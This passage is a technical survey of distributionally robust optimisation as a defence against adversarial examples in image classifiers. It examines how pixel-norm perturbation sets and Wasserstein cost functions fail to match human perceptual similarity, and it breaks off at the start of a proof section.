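# Distributionally robust optimisation against adversarial examples without a reliable measure of perceptual similarity

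## Adversarial examples, distributionally robust optimisation and the ambiguity set

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model err, usually by a change that a person would not notice or would consider irrelevant. Typically, an attacker shifts some pixel values in a photograph that a classifier labels correctly, and the classifier then gives a different label to what still looks like the same picture. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making decisions when the true probabilities are uncertain. It picks the decision that does best under the worst distribution in a chosen family. Researchers often present DRO as a defence against adversarial examples, but to use it that way they need a rule for which altered pictures count as the same picture to a person. The usual rule is a distance between pixel values, which matches human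 vision poorly.

### Small changes that fool a classifier

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started with a correctly classified image x, chose a wrong label, and searched for the change r with the smallest Euclidean length that made the classifier give x + r that label. They found such a change for every image and every network they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random noise does far less harm. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got about half of them right. Deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

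In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for tiny changes to many input values to add up to a large change in output, an explanation that has little to do with vision. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n input values by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the output rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The rise therefore grows with the number of values, even if ε stays tiny. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifting each by 0.01 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raises the output by about 31m. Their one-step attack on deep networks moves each pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the model's loss. With ε at 0.25, it made one digit classifier misclassify 89.4%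 of the altered test images.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that, after a decade of work, neural networks are still far less robust than human vision.

### From average loss to the worst case

Ordinary training aims at a good average. Write z for an example (a picture with its label), w for the model's parameters and ℓ(z, w) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. If the examples follow a distribution P, the expected loss is

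$$C_P(w) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,[\ell(z,w)],$$

and training looks for the w that makes it small, with the average over the training set as an estimate. An attacker's pictures have practically no weight in that average, since they hardly ever turn up by chance. A model can therefore have an excellent average and still fail on a slightly altered copy of almost every picture.

Goodfellow and colleagues put altered pictures into the training itself. With half the weight of the loss on clean digits and half on attacked ones, a network's error under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a general objective:

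$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\,\ell\big((x+\delta,\,y),\,w\big)\Big].$$

Here x is the picture, y is its label, and S is the set of changes δ that an imagined adversary can make. The altered versions x + δ make up the perturbation set of x. Adversarial training trains the network on the worst version that an attack can find in this set. Mądry and colleagues used an attack called projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the picture in small steps that raise the loss, and moves it back to the nearest allowed picture whenever a step leaves the set. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best networks were 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images of ten kinds of object. Borji (2026)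 notes in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* that adversarial training and its variants are still the most widely used defences.

DRO has a separate history, mostly in operations research and statistics. The survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, places it between two other approaches. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and minimises the expected loss under it. Robust optimisation drops the probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome in a set. DRO keeps probabilities but allows that nobody knows them exactly; its pioneer was Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied a newsvendor ordering stock with only the mean and variance of demand to go on. The family of distributions under consideration is the ambiguity set, Q, and the problem is

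$$\min_w\; \max_{P\in Q}\; C_P(w).$$

DRO chooses the parameters that minimise the highest expected loss over the distributions in Q. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) illustrates this with a Q of two distributions, a majority and a minority population that need different decision boundaries. A linear classifier trained on the average loss got 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority right. The same kind of classifier trained with DRO got 83% and 82% right.

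### How a perturbation set generates an ambiguity set

Adversarial training takes a worst case for each picture separately, whereas DRO takes one over whole distributions. The construction that Słowik and Bottou use shows why the two agree. It uses functions φ that map each picture to some member of its own perturbation set. Applying one such φ to every picture drawn from P gives pictures that follow a new distribution, P_φ. The ambiguity set is the set of distributions P_φ for all such functions φ.

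Suppose the data consist of two equally likely pictures, each with three permitted versions, the original among them. There are then 3 × 3 = 9 functions φ and nine distributions in Q. Let the losses be 0.1 (original), 0.4 and 2.0 for the first picture, and 0.2 (original), 1.5 and 0.3 for the second. The average loss on the originals is 0.15. The worst of the nine distributions pairs 2.0 with 1.5, for an expected loss of 1.75, which is also what comes out if one takes the worst version of each picture and averages. The general argument is no longer than that. No φ can do more harm to a picture than its worst version does, and the φ that sends every picture to its worst version does exactly that much harm. So, technical conditions aside,

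$$\max_{\varphi}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\ell((\varphi(x),y),w)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} \ell((x',y),w)\Big],$$

where S(x) is the perturbation set of x. With real images the permitted changes vary continuously, and Q is infinite.

Mathematicians often state the same equivalence using a transport cost, which DRO assigns to turning one input into another. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, 2026) sets this cost to zero for any move within a distance ε and to infinity for any move beyond it. The cost is also infinite for any change of label, so the adversary can change only the picture.

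Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that adversarial training in effect replaces the human labeller with a rule that copies labels from nearby points. The copied label is right only if people would give the altered picture the same label. The radius of a perturbation set is therefore a claim about human vision, and collecting more labelled photographs would not test it. By contrast, when an ambiguity set represents statistical uncertainty, an analyst can shrink it as observations accumulate, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that the problem then approaches ordinary stochastic programming.

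### Three ways to measure a pixel change

Most of this literature defines the perturbation set as a ball containing every picture within a distance ε of the original under some Lp norm. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found this definition in well over fifty papers. Three norms are common. L0 counts the pixels that change, though for colour images some authors count each colour value separately. L2 is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value.

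Changing two pixels of a greyscale digit with values from 0 to 1, one by +0.3 and the other by −0.4, gives an L0 distance of 2, an L2 distance of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and an L∞ distance of 0.4. The table compares this change with two others.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels, by +0.3 and −0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| One pixel, from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All 3,072 values of a small colour image, by 8/255 each | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031 |

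Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm. Flipping a single pixel from black to white is the smallest possible change under L0 and the largest possible under L∞.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified L∞ by the precision of stored images. An 8-bit image stores each value in steps of 1/255, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than one step. This argument does not cover the usual radius for CIFAR-10, 8/255, which Salvatore and colleagues also adopt. Choosing a radius of eight steps relies on people not minding the change. Mądry and colleagues wanted the perturbation set to capture perceptual similarity, took the L∞ ball as a natural choice, and left better notions of similarity to future research. Pixel norms are still widely used, although their relation to human perception "is not straightforward", according to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms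 in Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

### Indistinguishable, or still the same label

An altered picture can count as similar to the original for human viewers in at least two senses, which are easily confused. People may be unable to tell the two pictures apart, or they may give both the same label. Indistinguishability is the stricter condition, because people who cannot tell two pictures apart have no grounds to label them differently. But people can easily tell a cropped or tilted photograph of a dog from the original and still label both as a dog.

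Real attackers seldom need to meet the stricter criterion, that a changed input be indistinguishable from the original. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a large added border, as long as they can follow the fight. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes and found no compelling case. They add that whether a viewer can spot a change depends on how much time the viewer has and whether they have a motive to look for differences, so even the strict criterion has no single threshold.

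The customary 8/255 limit seems to fall between the two. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) covers an attack within that limit on models that take both pictures and text. The altered pictures had an average LPIPS of 0.067 from their originals. LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) is a distance computed from a neural network's internal activations, and it is lower for pictures that should look more alike. A near-lossless JPEG copy of the same picture scored 0.006, and a two-pixel crop followed by resizing scored 0.074. The change was visible on close inspection in a minority of the pictures, which rules out strict indistinguishability. Still, a change on the scale of a two-pixel crop would presumably lead few people to rename what they see.

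The label is the criterion that matters for training a classifier, because the loss compares the model's answer with a label copied from the original image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make this criterion exact by assuming a labelling oracle, a function that returns the label people would give an image, or a "garbage" value if they could give none. A model makes a sensitivity error when it changes its answer although the human label stays the same, and an invariance error when it keeps its answer although the human label changes.

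Excessive invariance can arise without adversarial training. Borji made large, visible changes to CIFAR-10 images, chosen so that a conventional classifier would keep its original, correct answer. The classifier did so on every image. At the largest changes, a second network, trained independently and used as a rough proxy for human viewers, classified only 48.5% of the images correctly. A pilot study with five people also suggested that the changes made the images harder to recognise. Images in which people can no longer name anything fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires people to assign a new label, not just to stop assigning the old one.

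### Necessary and sufficient distance bounds

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give two logical conditions for a distance bound D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is the distance and ε the limit. The bound is necessary for similarity if every picture similar to x satisfies it, and sufficient if every picture that satisfies it is similar to x. An ideal perturbation set meets both conditions. Raising ε makes the first easier to meet and the second harder.

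Whether a bound is adequate also depends on whether similar pictures must be indistinguishable or only share a label. A bound tight enough to ensure that pictures are indistinguishable also ensures that they keep their label, but a bound that preserves the label may allow visible changes. A bound wide enough to include every picture with the same label also includes every indistinguishable one.

A small distance in a pixel norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceptual similarity. People barely notice when a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that for most images the change is large in any Lp norm, since each pixel now holds its neighbour's value. Sharif and colleagues give figures for two small pictures, a dog and a horse, that a classifier labelled "cat" and "truck" after a slight rotation and shift. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values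 had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83, about nine times what a change of 8/255 in every value produces, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Images can also be close in a pixel norm and look different. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and Sharif and colleagues found that small distances failed to ensure similarity for all three norms in studies with human participants.

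### The two faults of an ambiguity set

When the bound is not a necessary condition for perceptual similarity, the ambiguity set Q omits the distributions that some harmless changes would produce, so the maximum is not taken over them. Mądry and colleagues state explicitly that a low worst-case loss is a guarantee only against the allowed perturbations. A model can perform very well inside the ball and still classify a tilted dog as a cat, which is a sensitivity error.

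When the bound fails to preserve meaning, the ambiguity set includes pictures whose meaning has changed, and these enter training with their old labels. This is worse than having wrong labels scattered through the data, because the adversary maximises the loss and so favours these pictures. Suppose a model correctly gives "5" a probability of 0.95 for the 3 that has become a 5, and gives "3" a probability of 0.02. The standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the recorded label, here "3", so the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. For a clean 3 that the model classifies correctly with probability 0.95, the loss is only about 0.05. The adversary therefore picks the 5, and the training objective rewards the model for calling it a 3, which is an invariance error. The push towards this error is stronger when the model classifies the altered digit more accurately.

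The same ball can include images of a different digit and exclude harmless changes to the original. An L0 ball of 20 pixels around that handwritten 3 contains a 5, but almost certainly leaves out the same 3 moved one pixel to the left. A smaller radius would remove the 5, but would also exclude more harmless versions of the 3.

Słowik and Bottou describe the same dilemma for DRO. A narrow perturbation set, such as one with a low cap on the change to any pixel, leaves the model open to attacks that exceed the cap but are still invisible. A broad set may include dithering patterns noisy enough to affect a human observer, and these hard cases can dominate the maximum loss. DRO then needs to subtract a calibration constant r_P from the loss on each distribution, so that it compares C_P(w) − r_P instead of C_P(w). An engineer can set these constants for a handful of subpopulations by training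 a separate model on each, but this is impossible for infinitely many perturbations.

They concluded in 2021 that DRO moves the problem of adversarial examples into the choice of the perturbation set and the allowances, rather than really solving it. They also concluded that using DRO for this purpose "might be fundamentally flawed" without a reliable perceptual distance, which is a measure of how different two images look to people. The question is how far that warning holds, and how far distances learned by neural networks can address it.

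## What Wasserstein robust optimisation guarantees, and how the cost function enters

The best-developed version of DRO against adversarial examples defines its ambiguity set using a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are by the minimum cost of transforming one into the other. Researchers have proved many results about this version, including upper bounds on a model's loss under attack. The proofs all assume that the cost function for altering an image is given.

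### From a price for pictures to a distance between distributions

Write c(z, z₀) for the transport cost of turning example z₀ into example z. It is never negative, and leaving an example alone costs nothing. A coupling of two distributions P and Q is a plan for turning one into the other. It specifies how much probability travels from each example to each other example, and the amounts must add up to P at one end and Q at the other. The Wasserstein distance is the average price of the cheapest plan:

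$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M}\;\mathbb{E}_{(Z,Z')\sim M}\,[c(Z,Z')],$$

where M runs over all couplings of P and Q.

In a simple example, each picture has a single pixel, and the cost is the squared difference in brightness. Q gives equal probability to brightness 0 and 1, and P gives equal probability to 0.1 and 0.8. Moving 0 to 0.1 and 1 to 0.8 has an average cost of (0.01 + 0.04)/2 = 0.025. Moving 0 to 0.8 and 1 to 0.1 has an average cost of 0.725. The distance between Q and P is the lower average cost, 0.025.

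The ambiguity set consists of every distribution within a budget ρ of the data distribution P₀. Early DRO mostly defined its ambiguity sets by fixing a few averages, such as the mean and variance, but Kuhn and colleagues point out that very different distributions can share them. Another option is a divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same examples. A divergence works well for reweighting examples already in the data. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over pictures that are not in the data, and a defence against altered pictures needs those.

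### The surrogate loss and the training algorithm

Finding the worst distribution in the ball looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, relied on a duality result that turns the search into a separate problem for each example. For a continuous loss and cost,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z,w)]\;=\;\inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_Q[\varphi_\gamma(Z,w)]\big\},$$

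$$\varphi_\gamma(z_0,w)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(z,w)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

The function φ_γ is the surrogate loss. The adversary may turn z₀ into anything, but pays γ for each unit of transport cost. (This penalty is different from Słowik and Bottou's calibration constants, which allow for how hard a distribution is, whatever its distance from the data.)

One half of the equality is easy to prove. For any P in the ball, some plan turns Q into P at an average cost of at most ρ. By the definition of φ_γ, the loss on each altered example is at most the surrogate loss of the original plus γ times the cost of the move. Averaging over examples shows that, for every γ, the expected loss under P is at most γρ plus the average surrogate loss. The harder half of the proof shows that the best γ makes this bound equal to the worst-case expected loss over the ball.

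Training a deep network against a chosen budget ρ is intractable. Sinha and colleagues instead fix the penalty γ and minimise the average surrogate loss. They therefore no longer choose ρ, which becomes the average transport cost of the adversary's perturbations under that penalty. Their algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Draw a training example z₀.
2. Starting from z₀, change the picture in small gradient steps that increase ℓ(z, w) − γc(z, z₀). The experiments used 15 steps. Call the result ẑ.
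3. Adjust the parameters w by one gradient step that lowers the loss on ẑ.

Mądry and colleagues' training is very similar, except that their adversary can move an input up to a distance ε without penalty, but no further. The Wasserstein method replaces this limit with a penalty that increases with distance. Training with it took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

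### Why a smooth loss and a large penalty help

Step 2 finds the true worst case only if gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Sinha and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the loss is smooth in the picture, so that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the penalty is large enough to outweigh any upward curve in the loss. The squared Euclidean cost ‖z − z₀‖² has a second derivative of 2 in every direction, so the second derivative of ℓ − γ‖z − z₀‖² is at most L − 2γ. If γ is greater than L/2, this bound is negative, so the function curves downward everywhere and has a single peak, which gradient ascent converges to quickly.

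For a single coordinate z, the loss sin z has L = 1, so any γ above 0.5 is enough. With γ = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, the penalised loss has two peaks, near 1.3 and −3.8, and gradient ascent that starts below about −2 ends at the lower one.

Many networks are not smooth because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), whose output has a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues proved that finding the worst case is NP-hard for such networks, so no efficient method is likely to exist. They recommended using a smooth alternative, the exponential linear unit. With smooth losses and a large enough γ, their algorithm approaches a stationary point of the training objective at the usual rate for such problems, with an error proportional to 1/√T after T steps.

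But a large penalty also limits how far the adversary moves an input. For a linear loss with gradient a, the best move under squared Euclidean cost is a/(2γ), so doubling the penalty halves the move. In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) argue that the assumption defeats its purpose for neural networks. L is very hard to bound, and even for a simpler constant, which limits how fast the network's output changes, loose upper bounds are on the order of a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. With a penalty of a million and a gradient of length 1, the adversary would move a picture by 0.0000005, far less than the 1/255 between neighbouring brightness levels, so the worst-case loss would be practically the same as the ordinary average loss.

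That may be too pessimistic for small networks, because the curvature near the data matters, rather than a bound over all possible inputs. Sinha and colleagues trained on MNIST with γ at about 0.37 and report that the inner problem was strongly concave (shaped like a single dome) for 98% of the training examples. When they halved γ, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of the examples. So there is a usable range of γ for digits, but it isn't wide.

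### The certificate

The duality result also gives a certificate, an upper bound on the loss under attack that one can compute from the training data. If the loss is bounded, then with high probability, for every w, ρ and γ at once,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(Z,w)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_\gamma(z_i,w)+\epsilon_n.$$

The left side concerns the true data distribution P₀, which nobody can observe in full. The last term, ε_n, accounts for having only n examples and shrinks roughly as 1/√n. If γ is 2, the average surrogate loss is 0.30 and the budget ρ is 0.05, then no distribution within that budget has an expected loss above 0.40 + ε_n. The bound is tightest when ρ equals the average value of the cost function over the adversary's perturbations of the training set.

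Sinha and colleagues concede that ε_n may be too large for security-critical use, because it grows with the complexity of the network, and their plots of the certificate omit it. A bound for a fixed set of test pictures doesn't need this term, and it also covers an adversary who can alter each picture up to a transport cost of ρ. Both bounds require the exact value of the surrogate loss. If gradient ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, the computed value is too small and the guarantee no longer holds.

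### Where the cost assumes similarity

For their main experiments with images, Sinha and colleagues chose the cost

$$c\big((x,y),(x',y')\big)=\|x-x'\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf{1}\{y\neq y'\},$$

where x is the picture, y is its recorded label, and the last factor is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it does not. (By convention, infinity times 0 is 0.) The infinite price, as in Kim and Kwon's version, stops the adversary from relabelling the data. But it applies to the recorded label, so an altered picture keeps its old one even if everybody would now call it something else.

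A small transport cost can be enough to change what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels. With brightness between 0 and 1, the transport cost is at most 20, and the label adds nothing because it was not changed. The slightly rotated and shifted dog in Sharif and colleagues' paper is still plainly a dog, but its transport cost is at least 250, only partly because the image has about four times as many pixel values. A certificate based on this cost can be valid for a model that classifies pictures differently from people.

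Making the cost of a label change finite instead of infinite would not help, because the adversary could then relabel any picture, still without regard to its content. The cost function lacks a term that depends on the altered picture and rises when people would stop giving it the old label.

The duality result allows such a term, provided that the cost stays continuous. Sinha and colleagues mention a cost that is infinite for changes outside a small region of the picture, to represent attacks confined to that region. Their fast algorithm also requires the cost to curve upwards in every direction around the original. The squared L∞ distance does not, so for that cost they used a heuristic without the same guarantee. A distance computed by a neural network may not curve upwards everywhere either, so the duality may still hold for DRO with perceptual costs even if the inner maximisation no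 longer has a single peak.

### Two coordinates, two costs

A loss with two inputs shows how much the worst case depends on the cost. Let the loss be a·z with a = (1, 1), which is the sum of the two coordinates, and let the budget be 1. Since the loss is linear and the costs below are convex, the worst distribution moves every example by the same amount.

Under squared Euclidean cost, the adversary maximises x + y subject to x² + y² ≤ 1, where (x, y) now denotes the move. The best move is about (0.71, 0.71), which raises the loss by about 1.41. The dual problem gives the same figure. The surrogate loss exceeds the ordinary loss by 1/(2γ), so the largest possible rise is the minimum of γ + 1/(2γ) over γ > 0, which is √2, at γ ≈ 0.71.

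Now suppose that people notice changes in the first coordinate ten times more easily, so that the right cost is 100x² + y². The best move becomes about (0.01, 0.995), almost entirely in the second coordinate, and raises the loss by only 1.005. Under this cost, the Euclidean move has a cost of 100 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 50.5, about fifty times the budget. Training with the Euclidean cost therefore protects the model mainly against a change that people would notice at once. The Euclidean certificate is still valid here, because its ball contains every move that the second cost allows, but it overstates how much the loss can rise. Reducing the Euclidean budget to 0.01 would exclude all the noticeable moves, but would guard against a rise of only 0.14, while an adversary limited by the second cost could still achieve 1.005.

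If people are instead ten times less sensitive to changes in the first coordinate, the cost is 0.01x² + y², and the adversary can raise the loss by 10.05 within the budget. The Euclidean certificate still gives a bound of 1.41, which is correct for the Euclidean ball but does not cover most of the changes that people would overlook.

### The MNIST results of 2017

Sinha and colleagues compared their method on MNIST with ordinary training and three forms of adversarial training: the one-step attack, an iterated version of it, and Mądry and colleagues' projected gradient descent. They matched the training budgets. All five networks classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly. Every adversarially trained network did better than the ordinary one under projected gradient attacks measured by L2 or L∞, and the network trained with Sinha and colleagues' method did best.

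The advantage did not extend to large perturbations. The differences between the methods narrowed with a bigger training budget. When the rival methods were trained against L∞ attacks with a large budget, the new method was still better on clean digits and small attacks but worse on large attacks, especially in L∞. Sinha and colleagues had predicted something like this, because with a small γ the method loses its guarantee and becomes "a heuristic just like the other approaches". They added that large L∞ changes can make a picture unrecognisable to people, so robustness to them gives little reassurance. That may be right, but they did not test this claim about human vision.

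They also lowered the penalty for altering an image of an 8 until each network misclassified it. Their own network classified the altered digit as a 3, and they judged its errors on this and other digits "reasonable to the human eye", because the changes made the digits look more like other digits. This was their own impression, not a study with participants. If they were right, the errors are a good sign for the network, but they also show a problem with the cost function, which still treats the image as an 8 when it now looks like a 3.

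### A limit for every picture, or only on average

Adversarial training in Mądry and colleagues' sense also belongs to this family. Let d be a distance between examples, and for a number p of at least 1 define

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_M\mathbb{E}_M\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

As p grows, the largest moves count for more. In the limit, W_∞ is the largest distance that any example moves under the best plan, ignoring events of probability zero. A budget of ε on W_∞ thus limits each picture separately. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) and *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) prove that DRO over this ball is equivalent to adversarial training, as it was for the ambiguity set built from the functions φ. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies this equivalence to training data that has been tampered with. If each picture has been changed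 by at most ε, the original distribution lies in the ball around the tampered one, so adversarial training also minimises an upper bound on the loss on the original data.

For finite p, the budget limits an average, so the adversary can move some pictures further than others. With ten pictures and a budget of 0.1, a pointwise adversary can move each picture by up to 0.1. With p = 1, the adversary can instead move one picture by 1 and leave the other nine unchanged. With p = 2, it can move that one picture by about 0.32. The finite-p adversary can also make any pointwise move, so it is at least as strong, and *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) describes it as strictly stronger.

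Assuming that labels stay fixed is a stronger assumption when the budget limits the average change across pictures than when it limits the change to each picture. Two pictures with values between 0 and 1 are at most 1 apart in L∞. With p = 1 and the customary radius of 8/255, the adversary can therefore replace 3.1% of the pictures with any others, such as a truck with a frog, and keep the old labels. With p = 2 the share is about 0.1%. For any finite p and any radius above zero, the ball therefore includes distributions in which some pictures have changed meaning. How much this matters in practice is less clear, because an adversary who only wants errors does better by slightly changing many pictures that are already close to a decision boundary.

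"Wasserstein distance" can also refer to a distance between two single pictures, whereas the distances so far compare two distributions over whole pictures. The single-picture version treats brightness as a quantity of material and measures how far it has to travel across the grid of pixels. If a white dot on a black background moves ten pixels to the right, the Wasserstein distance between the two pictures is 10, and if it moves one pixel, the distance is 1 (with brightness 1 and distance measured in pixels). The Euclidean distance is √2 for both moves, because two pixels change fully either way. The Wasserstein distance between pictures therefore comes closer to treating a small shift as a small change. Sinha and colleagues' method lacks this property because its distance between distributions is built on the ordinary Euclidean distance between pictures. The pixel version could be used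 as the cost instead, but that would be a separate choice, resting on its own assumption about what people see.

### Later frameworks

Much of the later work improves the optimisation or the statistics. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, expressed several popular training methods as Wasserstein DRO, including TRADES, which penalises differences between the model's predictions on the original and altered pictures. To do this for TRADES, they keep a copy of the original beside the altered version and assign an infinite cost to changing either the copy or the label. The TRADES penalty compares the prediction on the altered picture with the model's own prediction on the original, rather than with the human label, so it still assumes that both pictures should get the same answer.

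Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, trained against the uneven adversary with p = 2. Their attack approximates the worst case for a small budget δ. It shifts every pixel value in a picture by the same amount, each in the direction that raises the loss, and the amount is proportional to how steeply the picture's loss rises. If that steepness is three times the root-mean-square across pictures, the attack first shifts each pixel value by 3δ, which is 24/255 when δ is 8/255.

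Fine-tuning five CIFAR-10 networks that were already robust to pointwise attacks improved the accuracy of all five under the p = 2 attack. The original TRADES network rose from 42.99% to 50.53% under that attack and from 57.05% to 59.99% under the pointwise one, while its clean accuracy fell from 84.92% to 83.71%. The three networks originally trained on extra data lost between 1.4 and 3.1 percentage points under the pointwise attack.

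Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, built stronger uneven attacks by also choosing how much of each picture's probability to move. In an earlier version of the work, they tested a CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% clean accuracy. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of pointwise attacks, to 46.46% under their attack with p = 2, and to 32.90% with p = 1.

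Le and colleagues also found a gap between the loss that certificates bound and the accuracy that users care about. Certificates usually bound cross-entropy, the common logarithmic loss, and a model with lower worst-case cross-entropy can be less accurate under attack. Suppose two models classify 100 pictures with two possible labels, and neither model's outputs change within the ball. The first gives the right label a probability of 0.501 every time, so it is always correct, with an average loss of 0.691. The second gives the right label a probability of 0.499 on 98 pictures and nearly 1 on the other two, so it is wrong 98% of the time, yet its average loss is lower, at 0.681. A low enough certificate still limits errors, because a misclassified picture has a loss of at least ln 2, about 0.69. A certified average loss of 0.07 therefore means that at most about 10% of pictures are misclassified.

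In robust overfitting, accuracy under attack on test pictures peaks during training and then declines. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, found that Wasserstein training does not prevent this. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of Bui and colleagues' method fell from a best of 53.23% to a final 46.60%, while that of ordinary adversarial training fell from 52.91% to 45.16%. Liu and colleagues added a second budget, which lets the adversary also reweight the altered pictures within a limited KL divergence. This lowered the best accuracy slightly, to 51.95%, but raised the final accuracy to 48.58%. The extra weight goes to the altered pictures with the highest loss. If the alterations have changed what some of those pictures show, the method will emphasise pictures whose labels are now wrong.

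Their accompanying guarantee seems not to apply at the scale of the experiments. It requires the KL budget times the number of training images to exceed m·ln(4/δ), where m is the number of balls of small radius δ needed to cover all possible examples. With a KL budget of 0.1 and 50,000 images, that product is 5,000. Liu and colleagues point out that natural images vary along far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But even two balls per dimension would make m about 67 million.

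Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues looked for a stronger adversary at moderate penalties, where the inner problem has many local maxima. They proved that reassigning an optimal adversary's altered examples among the originals cannot lower the total squared distance. Running gradient ascent separately on each example generally violates this condition in two or more dimensions. One of their remedies runs the ascent on a batch of examples in parallel, then matches the end points to the originals to minimise the total squared distance. The other trains a network whose form guarantees the condition, and it gave the strongest overall robustness in their tests. Both bring the adversary closer to the worst case for squared Euclidean cost. If that function assigns the wrong cost to a change, a better optimiser increases the effect of the error.

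*Perturbation-Aware Distributionally Robust Optimization for Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to restricting the kind of change as well as its size, but it studies how to recover a signal from a distorted measurement, such as a sharp image from a blurred one, rather than classification. Its ambiguity set contains only distributions that lie within a Wasserstein-type ball and result from a prescribed family of disturbances, such as Gaussian noise in the measurement. The paper proves only an upper bound on the worst case, whereas Sinha and colleagues had an equality. The approach suits instruments because engineers often know what kind of noise they produce. For a classifier, the prescribed family would have to be the changes that don't alter people's answers, which no physical model of a camera specifies.

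None of these frameworks comes with a test of whether its cost function matches human judgement. The table lists each cost function and what the experiments measured instead.

| Work | Cost of altering the input | Cost of changing the label | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and colleagues | Squared L2; squared L∞ in a heuristic variant | Infinite | Error under attack on MNIST; a pole-balancing task |
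| Bui and colleagues | Any suitable distance | Infinite | Accuracy under attack |
| Bai and colleagues | L∞ | Infinite | Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 |
| Le and colleagues | Any Lp norm | Infinite | Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |
| Liu and colleagues | L∞ in the experiments | A very large number | Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 |
| Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues | Squared L2 | No separate rule in the general formulation | Regression, CIFAR-10 and control tasks |
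| van Maarschalkerwaart and colleagues | Euclidean, within a prescribed family | No labels | Matrix inversion and image deblurring |

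## The proof that robust optimisation amounts to training on a distribution fixed by the ambiguity set

The duality result behind Wasserstein DRO helps to compute the worst case for a given model. Słowik and Bottou proved that a model trained to minimise that worst case is also a stationary point of the ordinary training loss on one particular distribution built from the ambiguity set. That distribution depends on what the set contains, so faults in the set can carry over to the model.

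### Two distributions and one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter w, and the ambiguity set contains two distributions with expected losses

$$C_1(w)=w^2,\qquad C_2(w)=(w-1)^2+0.5.$$

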